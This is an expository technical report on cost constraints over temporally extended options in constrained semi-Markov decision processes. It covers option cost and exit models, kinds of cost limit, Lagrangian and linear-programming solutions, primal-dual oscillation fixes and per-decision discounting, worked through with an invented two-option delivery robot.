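# Cost constraints over temporally extended options in constrained semi-Markov decision processes

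## Options, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level, the manager, picks a course of action that lasts many time steps, such as driving to a charging station, and a lower level, the worker, carries it out one small movement at a time. The manager picks again only when that course of action ends, so it makes far fewer decisions than a single-level learner would. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, gives an example in which hundreds of primitive steps are reduced to a handful of choices.

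Many applications also limit costs that are separate from reward, such as energy use or collisions. The limit applies to the whole system, but the costs arise while the worker is in control, and the manager can respond only between courses of action. A designer has to decide how to assign those costs to the manager's choices, how much to discount a cost that arises late in a long course of action, and which units to use when comparing the result with the limit. When the courses of action stay fixed and the designer knows their consequences, the costs can be accounted for exactly.

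### The constrained Markov decision process

The base model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t, takes a primitive action a_t, receives a reward r_t and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts a little less than half as much as one received now.

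A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c_t at each step and a cost limit d:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the constraint on expected cost used here among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to expected cost having the same structure as expected reward, so the same methods can compute both. The constraint also suits Lagrange multipliers, which weight cost against reward. In the survey, cost can have its own discount factor, but this report uses a single γ for both cost and reward.

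A finite MDP with no cost limit always has an optimal deterministic policy, but if a limit is added, the best policy may have to randomise (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*).

The limit also applies only to the expected cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit. They found much the same in trained policies. On one simulated navigation task, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a widely used algorithm, averaged a cost of 19 per episode against the limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

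### Options and the process they induce

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the manager's courses of action their standard form and called them options. An option o has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, an internal policy that picks primitive actions while it runs, and a rule that gives, for each state it reaches, the probability that it ends there. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it ends once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step.

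The manager's policy μ(o|s) gives the probability of choosing option o in state s. The chosen option runs for τ steps. This duration may be random, and the manager chooses again only after the option ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure* refers to this as call-and-return execution.

The manager faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP, because its decisions take different amounts of time. An SMDP is defined by an expected discounted reward for each state and choice, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to get there. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP when the manager chooses only among those options and runs each to its end. This holds because, once an option has started in a known state, what happens until it ends depends on nothing earlier, so the rewards, end states and durations all have well-defined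 distributions. The result requires that the options stay fixed and that each runs to its end. If the worker is still learning, its options are changing and so is the SMDP. If something can interrupt an option partway, the call-and-return assumption fails.

A constrained SMDP is an SMDP with a cost and a limit on that cost. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) defines it much like a CMDP, except that the transition model becomes p(s', τ | s, o), the joint probability of the next state and the number of steps taken. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), an early work on "safe options", set no cost limit and instead penalised the variability of outcomes, measured by the variance of the learner's prediction errors.

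### The manager's cost equation

To account for cost, the manager needs two quantities for each option. One is the option cost, the expected discounted cost between the option's start in s and its end:

C_o(s) = E[Σ γ^i c_i], summed over i = 0, 1, …, τ − 1,

where c_i is the cost i steps after the start. The other is the discounted exit model:

P_o(s'|s) = E[γ^τ ; the option ends in s'].

The notation after the semicolon means that runs ending anywhere other than s' count as zero. P_o therefore combines the probability that the option ends in s' with how long it takes to get there, and its values over all s' add up to less than 1. Sutton and colleagues define the same pair with reward in place of cost.

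An option's mean duration cannot replace its exit model. Suppose an option takes 2 steps half the time and 20 steps the other half. At γ = 0.95, the expected discount is (0.9025 + 0.3585)/2 = 0.630, but discounting by the mean duration of 11 steps gives 0.569. A manager that applied one factor of γ per option, regardless of its duration, would use 0.95, which is even less accurate.

Now write V_C(s) for the expected discounted cost of the whole system when the manager starts choosing in s. By definition this is the cost of the flattened policy, the stream of primitive actions that manager and worker produce together:

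V_C(s) = E[Σ γ^t c_t], summed over all t from 0.

Split the sum at the moment τ when the first option ends. The terms before τ have expectation C_o(s). Every later term contains the factor γ^τ, and once that factor comes out, what remains is the discounted cost of a fresh start in the state s' where the option ended. Its expectation is V_C(s'), because the manager's next choice depends only on s'. Averaging over end states, durations and the manager's own choice gives

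V_C(s) = Σ_o μ(o|s) [C_o(s) + Σ_s' P_o(s'|s) V_C(s')].

The derivation uses no approximations. Every option lasts at least one step, so the exit values sum to at most γ, and the equation has a single solution. If C_o and P_o are exact, that solution is the flattened policy's cost.

The flattened policy depends on the running option as well as the state, since two options may act differently in the same state. The pair of state and running option forms an ordinary Markov chain, which Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) write out step by step in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. Summing discounted costs along this chain must also give V_C.

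Sutton and colleagues conclude that a plan made with correct option models achieves its predicted value for reward. The same holds for cost, so if the manager computes an expected cost of at most d from exact models, the composed system's expected cost is also at most d.

With inexact models the guarantee goes, unless the errors happen to cancel. Let hats mark the manager's estimates, and hold μ fixed. Subtracting the true equation from the estimated one leaves, for a single option that always returns to its starting state,

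error in V_C = [error in C_o + (error in P_o) × V_C] / (1 − P̂_o).

For short options, P̂_o is close to 1, so the denominator magnifies a small error in either model several times.

### A delivery robot

In an invented example, a robot has two options, Short and Long, which both start and end at the same depot. Short takes 4 steps and incurs a cost of 1 on its last step, while Long takes 10 steps and incurs no cost. Each option makes one delivery, which earns a reward of 1 on the option's last step. The robot keeps making deliveries indefinitely, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

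Short's only cost comes three steps after the start, so its option cost is 0.95³ = 0.857, and its exit discount is 0.95⁴ = 0.815. If the manager always chooses Short, the cost equation reads V_C = 0.857 + 0.815 V_C, and so

V_C = 0.857/(1 − 0.815) = 4.62,

carrying the unrounded values through the division. The step-by-step sum agrees. Costs of 1 fall at t = 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, which gives 0.857 + 0.698 + 0.569 + 0.463 + …. The running total is 2.59 after four deliveries, 4.03 after ten and 4.55 after twenty, and it converges to 4.62.

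Always choosing Long gives a discounted reward of 0.95⁹/(1 − 0.95¹⁰) = 1.57 at zero cost. Always choosing Short gives a discounted reward of 4.62 and an equal cost, since reward and cost arrive together. Without a limit on cost, the manager would therefore never choose Long.

A manager that tosses a fair coin at the depot has

V_C = ½(0.857 + 0.815 V_C) + ½(0 + 0.599 V_C),

which gives V_C = 1.46. Half the choices are Short, yet the cost is under a third of 4.62, because Long takes up most of the robot's time.

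In this example, a modelling error can lead the manager to exceed the cost limit. Suppose the manager has Short's option cost right but believes the trip takes 5 steps. The manager's exit discount then drops to 0.774, and its cost estimate drops to 0.857/(1 − 0.774) = 3.79. Under a limit of 4, it would judge Short safe to use every time, although the true cost is 4.62.

### Three kinds of limit

The robot's total of 4.62 is discounted, so early costs count more than late ones. Other work limits the undiscounted total, which counts every cost in an episode equally. Some limits instead apply to the average cost per step over an unlimited run, which no finite stretch of behaviour can affect. Shwartz and Altman (1991) treated discounted, average and finite-horizon constraints as separate types. The average suits systems with no natural end, such as a wireless sensor described by Aggarwal and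 colleagues that must send as many packets as it can while keeping its average power under a cap.

Limits on discounted and undiscounted cost are different constraints, but papers describe both as standard. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a limit on expected discounted cost as the standard CMDP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use "standard" for a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost of an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

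The robot shows how far apart the measures can lie. Give the manager a clock, so that it can change its habits partway through:

| Manager's policy | Discounted total (γ = 0.95) | Total over 1,000 steps | Long-run average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Short | 4.62 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Short for 20 steps, then always Long | 2.97 | 5 | 0 |
| Long for 100 steps, then always Short | 0.03 | 225 | 0.25 |

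The manager that starts with Long satisfies a discounted limit of 1, but the one that starts with Short violates it. Under an episode limit of 25 or an average limit of 0.1, only the manager that starts with Short is allowed. When every episode has the same length H, an episode limit of d is equivalent to a limit of d/H on the average within the episode. This is no longer true if episodes can stop early. For example, a robot that accumulates a cost of 5 before crashing on step 10 has a lower total than one that accumulates a cost of 20 over 1,000 steps, but a far higher average.

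Practical systems often mix discounted and undiscounted measures. In the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the learned value functions train on discounted targets, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) explicitly corrects for the mismatch by multiplying the episode limit by (1 − γ^H)/((1 − γ)H). This puts the limit in the same units as the cost critic, the learned function that estimates future discounted cost. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the factor is almost exactly 0.1, so an episode limit of 10 becomes 1.0.

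The factor would be right if cost were spread evenly over the episode, and Li and colleagues call it only "a scale calibration". For the robot, with γ = 0.95, it is 0.02. It converts the always-Short policy's raw cost of 250 to 5.0, fairly close to the true discounted cost of 4.62. But it converts a raw cost of 5 to 0.1 when the true discounted cost is 2.97, and 225 to 4.5 when the true one is 0.03. Li and colleagues sensibly use the raw costs of completed episodes, not the critic, to decide how heavily to penalise cost.

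Guarantees for discounted cost do not carry over to average cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) bounds how far an update can push discounted cost past the limit. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) shows that this bound, rescaled to a per-step average, goes to infinity as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The paper derives a bound for average cost that depends on how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour.

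The manager's equation also needs adjusting. For a limit on the undiscounted total cost of an episode, γ becomes 1, the option cost is a plain expected sum and the exit model is a plain probability. The solution stays finite only if episodes are sure to end. If episodes have a fixed length, the manager's state must include the time left, because a Short trip that begins three steps before the end never reaches its costly step. For a limit on average cost per step, the manager divides the expected undiscounted cost of a choice by its expected duration. The coin-tossing manager averages a cost of 0.5 and a duration of 7 steps per choice, which gives 0.071 per step.

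## Lagrange multipliers in constrained semi-Markov decision processes

The coin-tossing robot averages a cost of 0.071 per step, so under a limit of 0.1 per step it could choose Short more often. Let p be the probability that the manager chooses Short at the depot. A choice incurs an average cost of p and lasts an average of 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p steps, so the cost rate is p/(10 − 6p), which reaches 0.1 at p = 0.625. At that value, a choice lasts 6.25 steps on average and makes one delivery, so the robot earns 1/6.25 = 0.16 per step, compared with 0.1 if it always takes Long and 0.25 if it always takes Short.

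Here the limit alone determines the answer, because there is one state and one probability to set. With more states, many managers meet the limit exactly but earn different rewards. The standard way to find the best of them is to maximize reward minus cost times a Lagrange multiplier, and operations researchers worked out in the 1980s when this gives the right answer.

### Putting a price on cost

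Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, began with the case in which every action lasts one step. They subtracted λ times the cost from the reward, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost, and solved the resulting unconstrained problem for every λ ≥ 0. The average cost of the best policy never increases as λ increases.

Suppose a policy f costs exactly d on average and no policy does better at price λ. Write R for average reward and K for average cost. For any other policy u,

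R(f) − λd ≥ R(u) − λK(u), and so R(f) ≥ R(u) + λ(d − K(u)).

If u satisfies the constraint, the last term is at least zero, so u cannot have a higher reward than f. It is therefore enough to find a multiplier and a policy that together satisfy these conditions.

Often no deterministic policy has an average cost of exactly the limit d. Beutler and Ross showed that, at a critical value of the Lagrange multiplier, two deterministic policies are both optimal, one with a cost above d and one with a cost below it. If the agent chooses between them with a biased coin at every decision, its average cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias makes it equal d. In a footnote, they warn against averaging the two policies' long-run behaviour to find that bias. In the robot's case, this would predict a cost of 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.156 at p = 0.625, but the true cost is 0.1.

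A year later they extended the analysis to SMDPs. Costs there could have a running component, which builds up for as long as an action lasts, and a switching component, which falls due at the change from one action to the next. A robot's power draw is a running cost, and a fee for each departure is a switching cost. In the vocabulary of options, both go into the expected undiscounted cost C_o(s), and the priced problem has the equation

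h(s) = max over o of [R_o(s) − λC_o(s) − g τ̄_o(s) + Σ_s' P(s'|s, o) h(s')].

R_o is the option's expected reward, τ̄_o its mean duration and P the plain probability of ending in s'. g is the best net reward (reward minus λ times cost) per time step, and h measures how much better it is to choose an option in one state than in another. Subtracting g τ̄_o accounts for the net reward the manager could get elsewhere in the time the option takes. For the robot, h cancels because there is only one state, and g is the larger of (1 − λ)/4 for Short and 1/10 for Long, which are equal at λ = 0.6.

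The optimal manager needs to randomise in at most one state. In every state, each of the two tied policies picks an option that attains the maximum in the equation. Any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest does the same, so it is also optimal at that multiplier. If we change the higher-cost policy into the lower-cost one, one state at a time, the average cost crosses d at some step. The policies before and after that step differ in a single state, and the manager only has to randomise there.

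For this argument, Beutler and Ross assumed that some state, such as the depot, is reachable from everywhere under every policy, so that long-run averages do not depend on the starting point. They also assumed that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit d. If d equals the lowest achievable cost, the critical multiplier can be infinite, and the method may then find no solution.

Long-run averages do not suit the many tasks that end. Huang and Guo (2012), in *Constrained Optimality for First Passage Criteria in Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the expected reward up to the moment the system first enters a target set of states, and limit the expected cost over the same period. If the target is a set of failure states and the reward is 1 per unit of time with no discounting, the problem is to maximise a machine's expected working life under a limit on its expected running cost.

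The discount rate may depend on the state and the action. An option that runs for τ steps at rate α multiplies everything after it by e^(−ατ), which equals γ^τ with γ = e^(−α) when α is the same for all states and actions. The optimal policy randomises in at most one state. The theorem requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a condition that keeps the totals finite. Without discounting, this condition forces every policy to reach the target set eventually, so the theorem does not cover a delivery robot that can keep returning to the depot for ever.

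### Averages per step, per run and per decision

Feinberg (1994), in *Constrained Semi-Markov decision processes with average rewards*, compared two definitions of average cost for decisions that differ in length. The time average divides the expected total cost by the time elapsed. The ratio average divides the expected total cost over the first n decisions by the expected time those decisions take. If the robot's manager tosses its coin again at every visit to the depot, both averages equal p/(10 − 6p).

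The time average and the ratio average differ if the manager picks an option at random at the start and then repeats it forever. Let q be the probability that it picks Short. The time average is 0.25q, since a fraction q of runs cost 0.25 per step and the others cost nothing. The ratio average is q/(10 − 6q). A limit of 0.1 therefore allows q up to 0.4 under the time average and up to 0.625 under the ratio average. The best reward is 0.16 under either definition, but a designer who set q = 0.625 under a time-average limit would incur a cost of 0.156 per step, exceeding the limit by more than half.

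Feinberg proved that optimal policies of this toss-once kind exist for both criteria, though they may differ between the two. If every policy settles into a single recurring set of states, there is also a policy that randomises at each decision and is optimal for both. Fresh tosses also let the costs even out over a long run. *Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Baykal-Gürsoy and Gürsoy, 2007) studies a limit on the average cost of the realised run, not just its expectation. The robot meets such a limit if it tosses afresh at each decision, but not if it tosses only once, because it then incurs a cost of 0.25 per step forever whenever Short comes up.

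A cruder mistake is to read the limit as 0.1 per decision. The manager would then choose Short one time in ten. An average choice would last 9.4 steps, so the cost rate would be 0.1/9.4 = 0.011 and the reward rate 0.106. The robot would use only about a tenth of the limit and give up a third of the achievable reward.

Converting the limit with a fixed duration can allow too much cost. The two options last 7 steps on a plain average, which gives an allowance of 0.7 per decision. But if the manager chooses Short 70% of the time, its choices last only 5.8 steps on average, and its cost rate is 0.7/5.8 = 0.121 per step, above the limit of 0.1. The correct allowance is 0.1 × 6.25 = 0.625 per decision. It depends on the manager's policy, so a designer can't fix it in advance.

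### A linear programme over option frequencies

When the option models are known, the manager's problem is a linear programme, and no search over prices is necessary. Let x(s, o) be the expected discounted number of times the manager starts option o in state s, with a start at time t counting γ^t. Let ρ be the distribution of the first state, and let C_o, R_o and P_o be the discounted cost, reward and exit models. The programme is

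maximise Σ x(s, o) R_o(s)

subject to Σ x(s, o) C_o(s) ≤ d, x(s, o) ≥ 0, and, for every state s',

Σ_o x(s', o) = ρ(s') + Σ_{s,o} P_o(s'|s) x(s, o).

The last line holds because every choice made in s' either starts the run or follows an option that ended in s'. The manager's policy, μ(o|s) = x(s, o)/Σ_o' x(s, o'), is each option's share of the choices made in state s. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, write the same programme for single-step actions, with γ times the transition probability in place of P_o.

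If the robot has a discounted cost limit of 2, the manager can start Short x_S = 2/0.857 = 2.33 times in discounted terms, since Short's option cost is 0.857. The bookkeeping equation x_S + x_L = 1 + 0.815x_S + 0.599x_L then gives x_L = 1.41. The manager therefore chooses Short with probability 2.33/3.75 = 0.62, and the discounted reward is 2.89.

For average cost, x(s, o) becomes the number of starts per time step. The exit model becomes a plain probability, ρ drops out, and an added constraint, Σ x(s, o) τ̄_o(s) = 1, requires the options to fill all the time. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) gives the single-step version, in which every duration is 1 and the frequencies add up to 1. For the robot, the programme is to maximise x_S + x_L subject to x_S ≤ 0.1 and 4x_S + 10x_L = 1. This gives x_S = 0.1 and x_L = 0.06, so the reward is 0.16 and Short's share is 0.1/0.16 = 0.625,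 as before. The average-cost programme uses only mean durations, whereas the discounted programme needs the whole distribution of durations.

The linear programme also bounds the randomisation needed under several cost limits. With n states in use, it has n independent equations, plus one row for each of the K cost limits. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than rows, so here at most n + K variables need to be positive. Each state in use has at least one positive variable, which leaves at most K extra options across all the states.

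Kallenberg explains that with averages, if some policies can trap the system in separate regions, there may be no optimal stationary policy under the constraints, and the best policy may have to change over time. The option set alone can create this problem, for example if no option leads out of a particular room. Checking that no policy splits the system this way is NP-complete in general, so designers of large models will usually have to assume that none does.

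### Why a fixed option set leaves no duality gap

Pricing and linear programming gave the robot the same answer, and for a fixed, finite option set they always do if some manager can meet the limit. At price λ, the dual function is the best priced reward plus a refund of λd. For the robot it is

D(λ) = max((1 − λ)/4, 0.1) + 0.1λ.

Every value of D is an upper bound on the reward of any manager within the cost limit, because the Lagrangian subtracts λ times the manager's cost and adds back λ times the limit, which is at least as large. D falls from 0.25 at λ = 0 to 0.16 at λ = 0.6 and then rises. This minimum equals the best reward achievable within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

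The reason is the shape of the set of achievable outcomes. By varying p from 0 to 1, the robot's manager can reach every point on the straight line R = 0.1 + 0.6K, from always Long to always Short. The multiplier, 0.6, is the slope of that line, so raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.006 to the reward per step. More generally, frequencies form a convex set, and both reward and cost are linear in them. *A Convex Analytic Framework for Ergodic Control of Semi-Markov Processes* proves convexity for long-run averages, with stationary strategies as the corners of the set. The manager has to randomise to reach the points between corners. Without randomising, it would have to choose Long every time and get a reward of 0.1, which is 0.06 less than it can get by randomising at the 0.10 limit.

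This applies to the frequencies, not to the policy's parameters. The robot's cost rate p/(10 − 6p) is nonlinear in p, and Lu and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian is in general not concave in the policy. A zero duality gap means that the right multiplier exists, but gradient steps on the policy may not find it.

It also doesn't cover behaviour outside the option set. Without Long, the lowest cost rate the manager can reach is 0.25, so no manager satisfies the limit of 0.1, and D(λ) = 0.25 − 0.15λ decreases without bound as λ increases. But a robot that could wait at the depot for six steps after each Short trip would meet the limit exactly.

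The multiplier λ indicates which new options would help. At λ = 0.6 the robot's time is worth 0.1 per step, so adding an option that starts and ends at the depot improves the optimum if its reward minus 0.6 times its cost exceeds 0.1 times its duration. A route that takes 6 steps, has a cost of 0.5 and makes one delivery meets this condition, since 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 exceeds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Re-solving the programme with this option gives x = 0.15 for the new route, 0.025 for Short and 0 for Long, and the reward rises from 0.16 to 0.175.

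### When workers learn at the same time

The analysis so far holds the options fixed. If the workers are still learning, the coefficients of the linear programme change while the manager is solving it, and even an improvement in a worker can push the cost rate over the limit. Suppose the worker learns to finish a Short trip in 3 steps instead of 4, at the same cost of 1. If the manager keeps p = 0.625, its choices now last 5.625 steps on average and its cost rate rises to 0.111. The tying price rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the correct p falls to 0.588.

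Convexity also becomes harder to guarantee, because averaging two workers' parameters does not generally average their costs and rewards, whereas averaging option frequencies does. A designer can restore convexity by drawing a complete manager-and-worker pair at random before each run, but a single run may then cost far more than d. If the workers can represent every policy, the flattened problem is an ordinary CMDP and has no duality gap. In practice, workers have limited networks and often separate objectives. For example, in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the manager is trained on external reward and the worker on an intrinsic reward for reaching subgoals. A multiplier that is correct for the manager's problem need not lead such a worker to the constrained optimum.

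### The primal-dual update

Learning systems seldom have the models that the linear programme requires, so they adjust the Lagrange multiplier by trial and error, using a primal-dual method. For a manager with an average-cost limit, one round of the method works as follows.

1. Hold λ fixed and run the current manager, recording each option's reward, cost and duration.
2. Improve the manager on reward minus λ times cost, charging for time as in the equation for h.
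3. Measure the whole system's cost K in the units of the limit, here cost per time step.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(K − d)), where η is a step size, and start again.

If the limit is on discounted cost, the manager discounts both reward and cost per step, and K becomes the expected discounted cost from the start.

Now let the robot's manager be deterministic, choosing whichever option is better at the current price. Below λ = 0.6 it always takes Short, K is 0.25 and the price goes up by 0.15η. Above 0.6 it always takes Long, K is 0 and the price comes down by 0.1η. With η = 1 and a start at 0.52, the rounds are:

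| Round | λ | Manager's choice | Cost rate | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | Short | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Long | 0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.57 | Short | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.72 | Long | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.62 | Long | 0 | 0.52 |

Round 6 repeats round 1. Averaged over the cycle, the cost rate is 0.1 and the reward rate is 0.16, both exactly right, but no manager in the cycle has a cost rate of 0.1. A smaller η keeps the multiplier closer to 0.6 without changing the two cost rates. Even at exactly 0.6, the tie does not show that the manager should choose Short 62.5% of the time.

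*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) infers from the zero duality gap that the multiplier approach converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data. This does not follow for the method's final policy, because in the robot example the manager's policy keeps cycling even though the gap is zero and the data are perfect.

### Smoothing the switch

Several papers from 2026 address this switching. They treat single-step actions, but a manager can use their updates if it measures violations in the same units as its limit. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that a widely studied primal-dual method oscillates on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the robot's. They explain that the usual guarantees cover only a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random.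 For the robot, the policy drawn would have a cost rate of 0.25 with probability 0.4 and of 0 otherwise. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) argues that the last policy is the one that matters, because designers deploy a single policy, not an average of all those from training.

Lu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to ties, which put a kink in the dual function, like the one in D at 0.6. They add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomising and removes the ties. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of each choice, the best p for the robot's manager is 0.93 at λ = 0.5, 0.625 at λ = 0.608 and 0.32 at λ = 0.7, and the cost rate falls gradually from 0.211 through 0.100 to 0.039. Starting from 0.52 with η = 1, λ now goes straight to 0.61 and stays there.

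In general the bonus also shifts the optimum, so the designer has to keep it small, which slows convergence. Getting the final policy within ε of the optimum takes the single-loop version on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors and given a good initial policy. Solving the policy problem accurately before each multiplier update reduces this to 1/ε².

The augmented Lagrangian in the same group's earlier paper adds a quadratic penalty on the violation. On the robot's line R = 0.1 + 0.6K, the manager maximises 0.1 + 0.6K − λ(K − d) − (β/2)(K − d)², where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best cost rate is K = d + (0.6 − λ)/β, as long as that lies between 0 and 0.25. With β = 2 and λ = 0.5 it is 0.15, and the textbook update, which adds β times the violation, raises λ to 0.6 in one step. However, an option no longer has a fixed priced reward, because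 the penalty depends on the cost of the whole policy. Lu and colleagues solve this harder subproblem with policy gradients. They report results comparable to established methods on simulated control tasks.

Another remedy corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses this method to train language models on human feedback, where it damps the oscillation between the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.

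In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) attribute oscillation to delay. Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, leaves the update of the multiplier λ unchanged but strengthens the policy's response during a violation. It does this by adding to λ a term proportional to the violation and inversely proportional to the squared slope of the cost. When the slope is steep, a small change in the policy is enough, so the correction is gentler. The extra term vanishes once the policy is back within the limit, and the solutions of the original problem stay the same.

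The robot example shows the effect of the correction alone, ignoring reward. At p = 1, the violation is 0.15 and the slope of p/(10 − 6p) is 0.625, so the full correction lowers p by 0.24, to 0.76. The next two corrections lower it to 0.642 and 0.625. In its experiments on navigation and locomotion, CSPO returned to safety faster than other primal-dual and penalty methods.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the multiplier λ for a fixed policy. If λ is chosen between 0 and some maximum to minimise the dual objective λ(d − K), it is 0 whenever the average cost K is below the limit d and the maximum whenever K is above it. An entropy bonus on the policy does not remove this jump. Their method adds a quadratic term in λ and a term that gives more weight to the costs of high-reward runs. The best multiplier is then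 unique and varies continuously with the data. It can also become positive before the average cost reaches the limit. If every run has the same cost, it becomes positive when that cost passes d/2.

A smooth price is not enough if the manager stays deterministic. With the robot's rates, their formula gives a price of β(2 × 0.25 − 0.1) = 0.4β when the manager always takes Short and 0 when it always takes Long, where β controls how strongly the price responds. If β is above 1.5, the price of Short exceeds 0.6, so the manager switches to Long, the price drops to 0 and the manager switches back. If β is below 1.5, the manager never leaves Short. The convergence theorem of Yu and colleagues therefore assumes an entropy-regularised policy and requires the combined response of policy and price to be weak enough. Even then, they converge to the constrained optimum, up to the entropy bonus, only if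 β has one particular value, which depends on the unknown optimal price.

Structural Dual Adaptation exceeded the cost limit much less often during training than a standard multiplier method did. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 25, it exceeded the limit in 6.7% of logged updates, compared with 38.7% for the standard method, at almost the same final reward. On a two-legged walker, the share was 13.0%, compared with 41.7%. Costs were steadier because the multiplier responded faster, changing about ten times as much per update as under the standard method.

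## Discounting per time step and per decision

The manager's cost equation discounts by elapsed time, so an option that runs for τ steps multiplies all later costs by γ^τ. Some hierarchical systems instead apply one factor per option, however long it lasts. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) do this in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, which uses tree search over subgoals for problems such as planning multi-day routes. They discount reward per step within a subgoal and then apply a fixed factor per decision, which they call an approximation that simplifies the search and stabilises training. Their travel budget is an undiscounted count of what remains, so the approximation affects only reward. If a manager had a limit on discounted cost, the choice of factor would also change the meaning of that limit.

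### Three discounts in one option

In *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) argue that discounting by elapsed time makes the manager short-sighted. At γ = 0.95, a 100-step option multiplies all later rewards by 0.006, so they barely affect the manager's choice.

The scale of the map can also reverse the manager's preference. Suppose one option leads to a reward of 1 ten steps away and another to a reward of 2 twenty steps away. The manager prefers the larger reward if 2γ²⁰ > γ¹⁰, which requires γ above 0.933. If every distance doubles but the options still lead to the same places, γ has to exceed 0.966. With γ = 0.95, the manager therefore picks the larger reward on the small map and the smaller reward on the large one.

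Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore split γ into three factors. The first, γ_r, discounts rewards inside the option, step by step. The second, γ_p, discounts what comes after the option, once for every step the option ran. The third, γ_d, applies once per decision. The exit model becomes

P_o(s'|s) = γ_d E[γ_p^τ ; the option ends in s'].

The standard model has γ_p = γ_r = γ and γ_d = 1. Pure per-decision discounting has γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1, so an option's duration no longer affects how much the future is discounted.

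Setting γ_p to 1 also makes the exit model easier to estimate, because random durations no longer add noise. If the manager estimates each exit model from n sampled runs, Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the resulting error in its values, with high probability, by a quantity proportional to

[(γ_p^m − γ_p^M) w + γ_p^m v] / (1 − γ_d γ_p^m) × 1/√n.

Here m and M are the shortest and longest durations, v measures how much the value varies among an option's possible end states, and w reflects the size of those values. The first term comes from the random duration and is zero when γ_p = 1.

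They plot only the numerator, but the denominator also matters. For durations between 2 and 10 steps and γ_d = 0.9, the coefficient of w falls from 1.70 at γ_p = 0.9 to 0.64 at γ_p = 0.99 and 0 at γ_p = 1. With γ_d = 1, it rises from 2.4 at γ_p = 0.9 to 3.8 at γ_p = 0.99. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on discounting per decision.

The drawback is bias, since the manager now computes a different total from the per-step one. The bound on the bias grows with the gap between γ_p and γ_r and with 1 − γ_d, though the two effects can offset each other. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that they cancel exactly if, for each option, start state and end state s', γ_d equals the ratio of the exit model computed with γ_r to the one computed with γ_p. At γ_p = 1, this ratio is the expected value of γ_r^τ over the runs that end in s'.

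For the delivery robot, which returns to its depot after every trip, the ratio is 0.815 for Short and 0.599 for Long, so no single factor per decision removes the bias for both. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that a designer is unlikely to know the ratio exactly, and suggest that an approximation may still help. But even an approximation requires information about durations, which setting γ_p to 1 was meant to avoid the need for.

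Per-decision discounting worked well for reward in the experiments. The first experiments used Four Rooms, a standard gridworld of connected rooms, with options that walk to the hallways and take a random action half the time. The loss from planning with estimated exit models followed the shape of the numerator when γ_p was reasonably high. Each option ended in a single hallway, so v was zero and the estimation noise disappeared at γ_p = 1.

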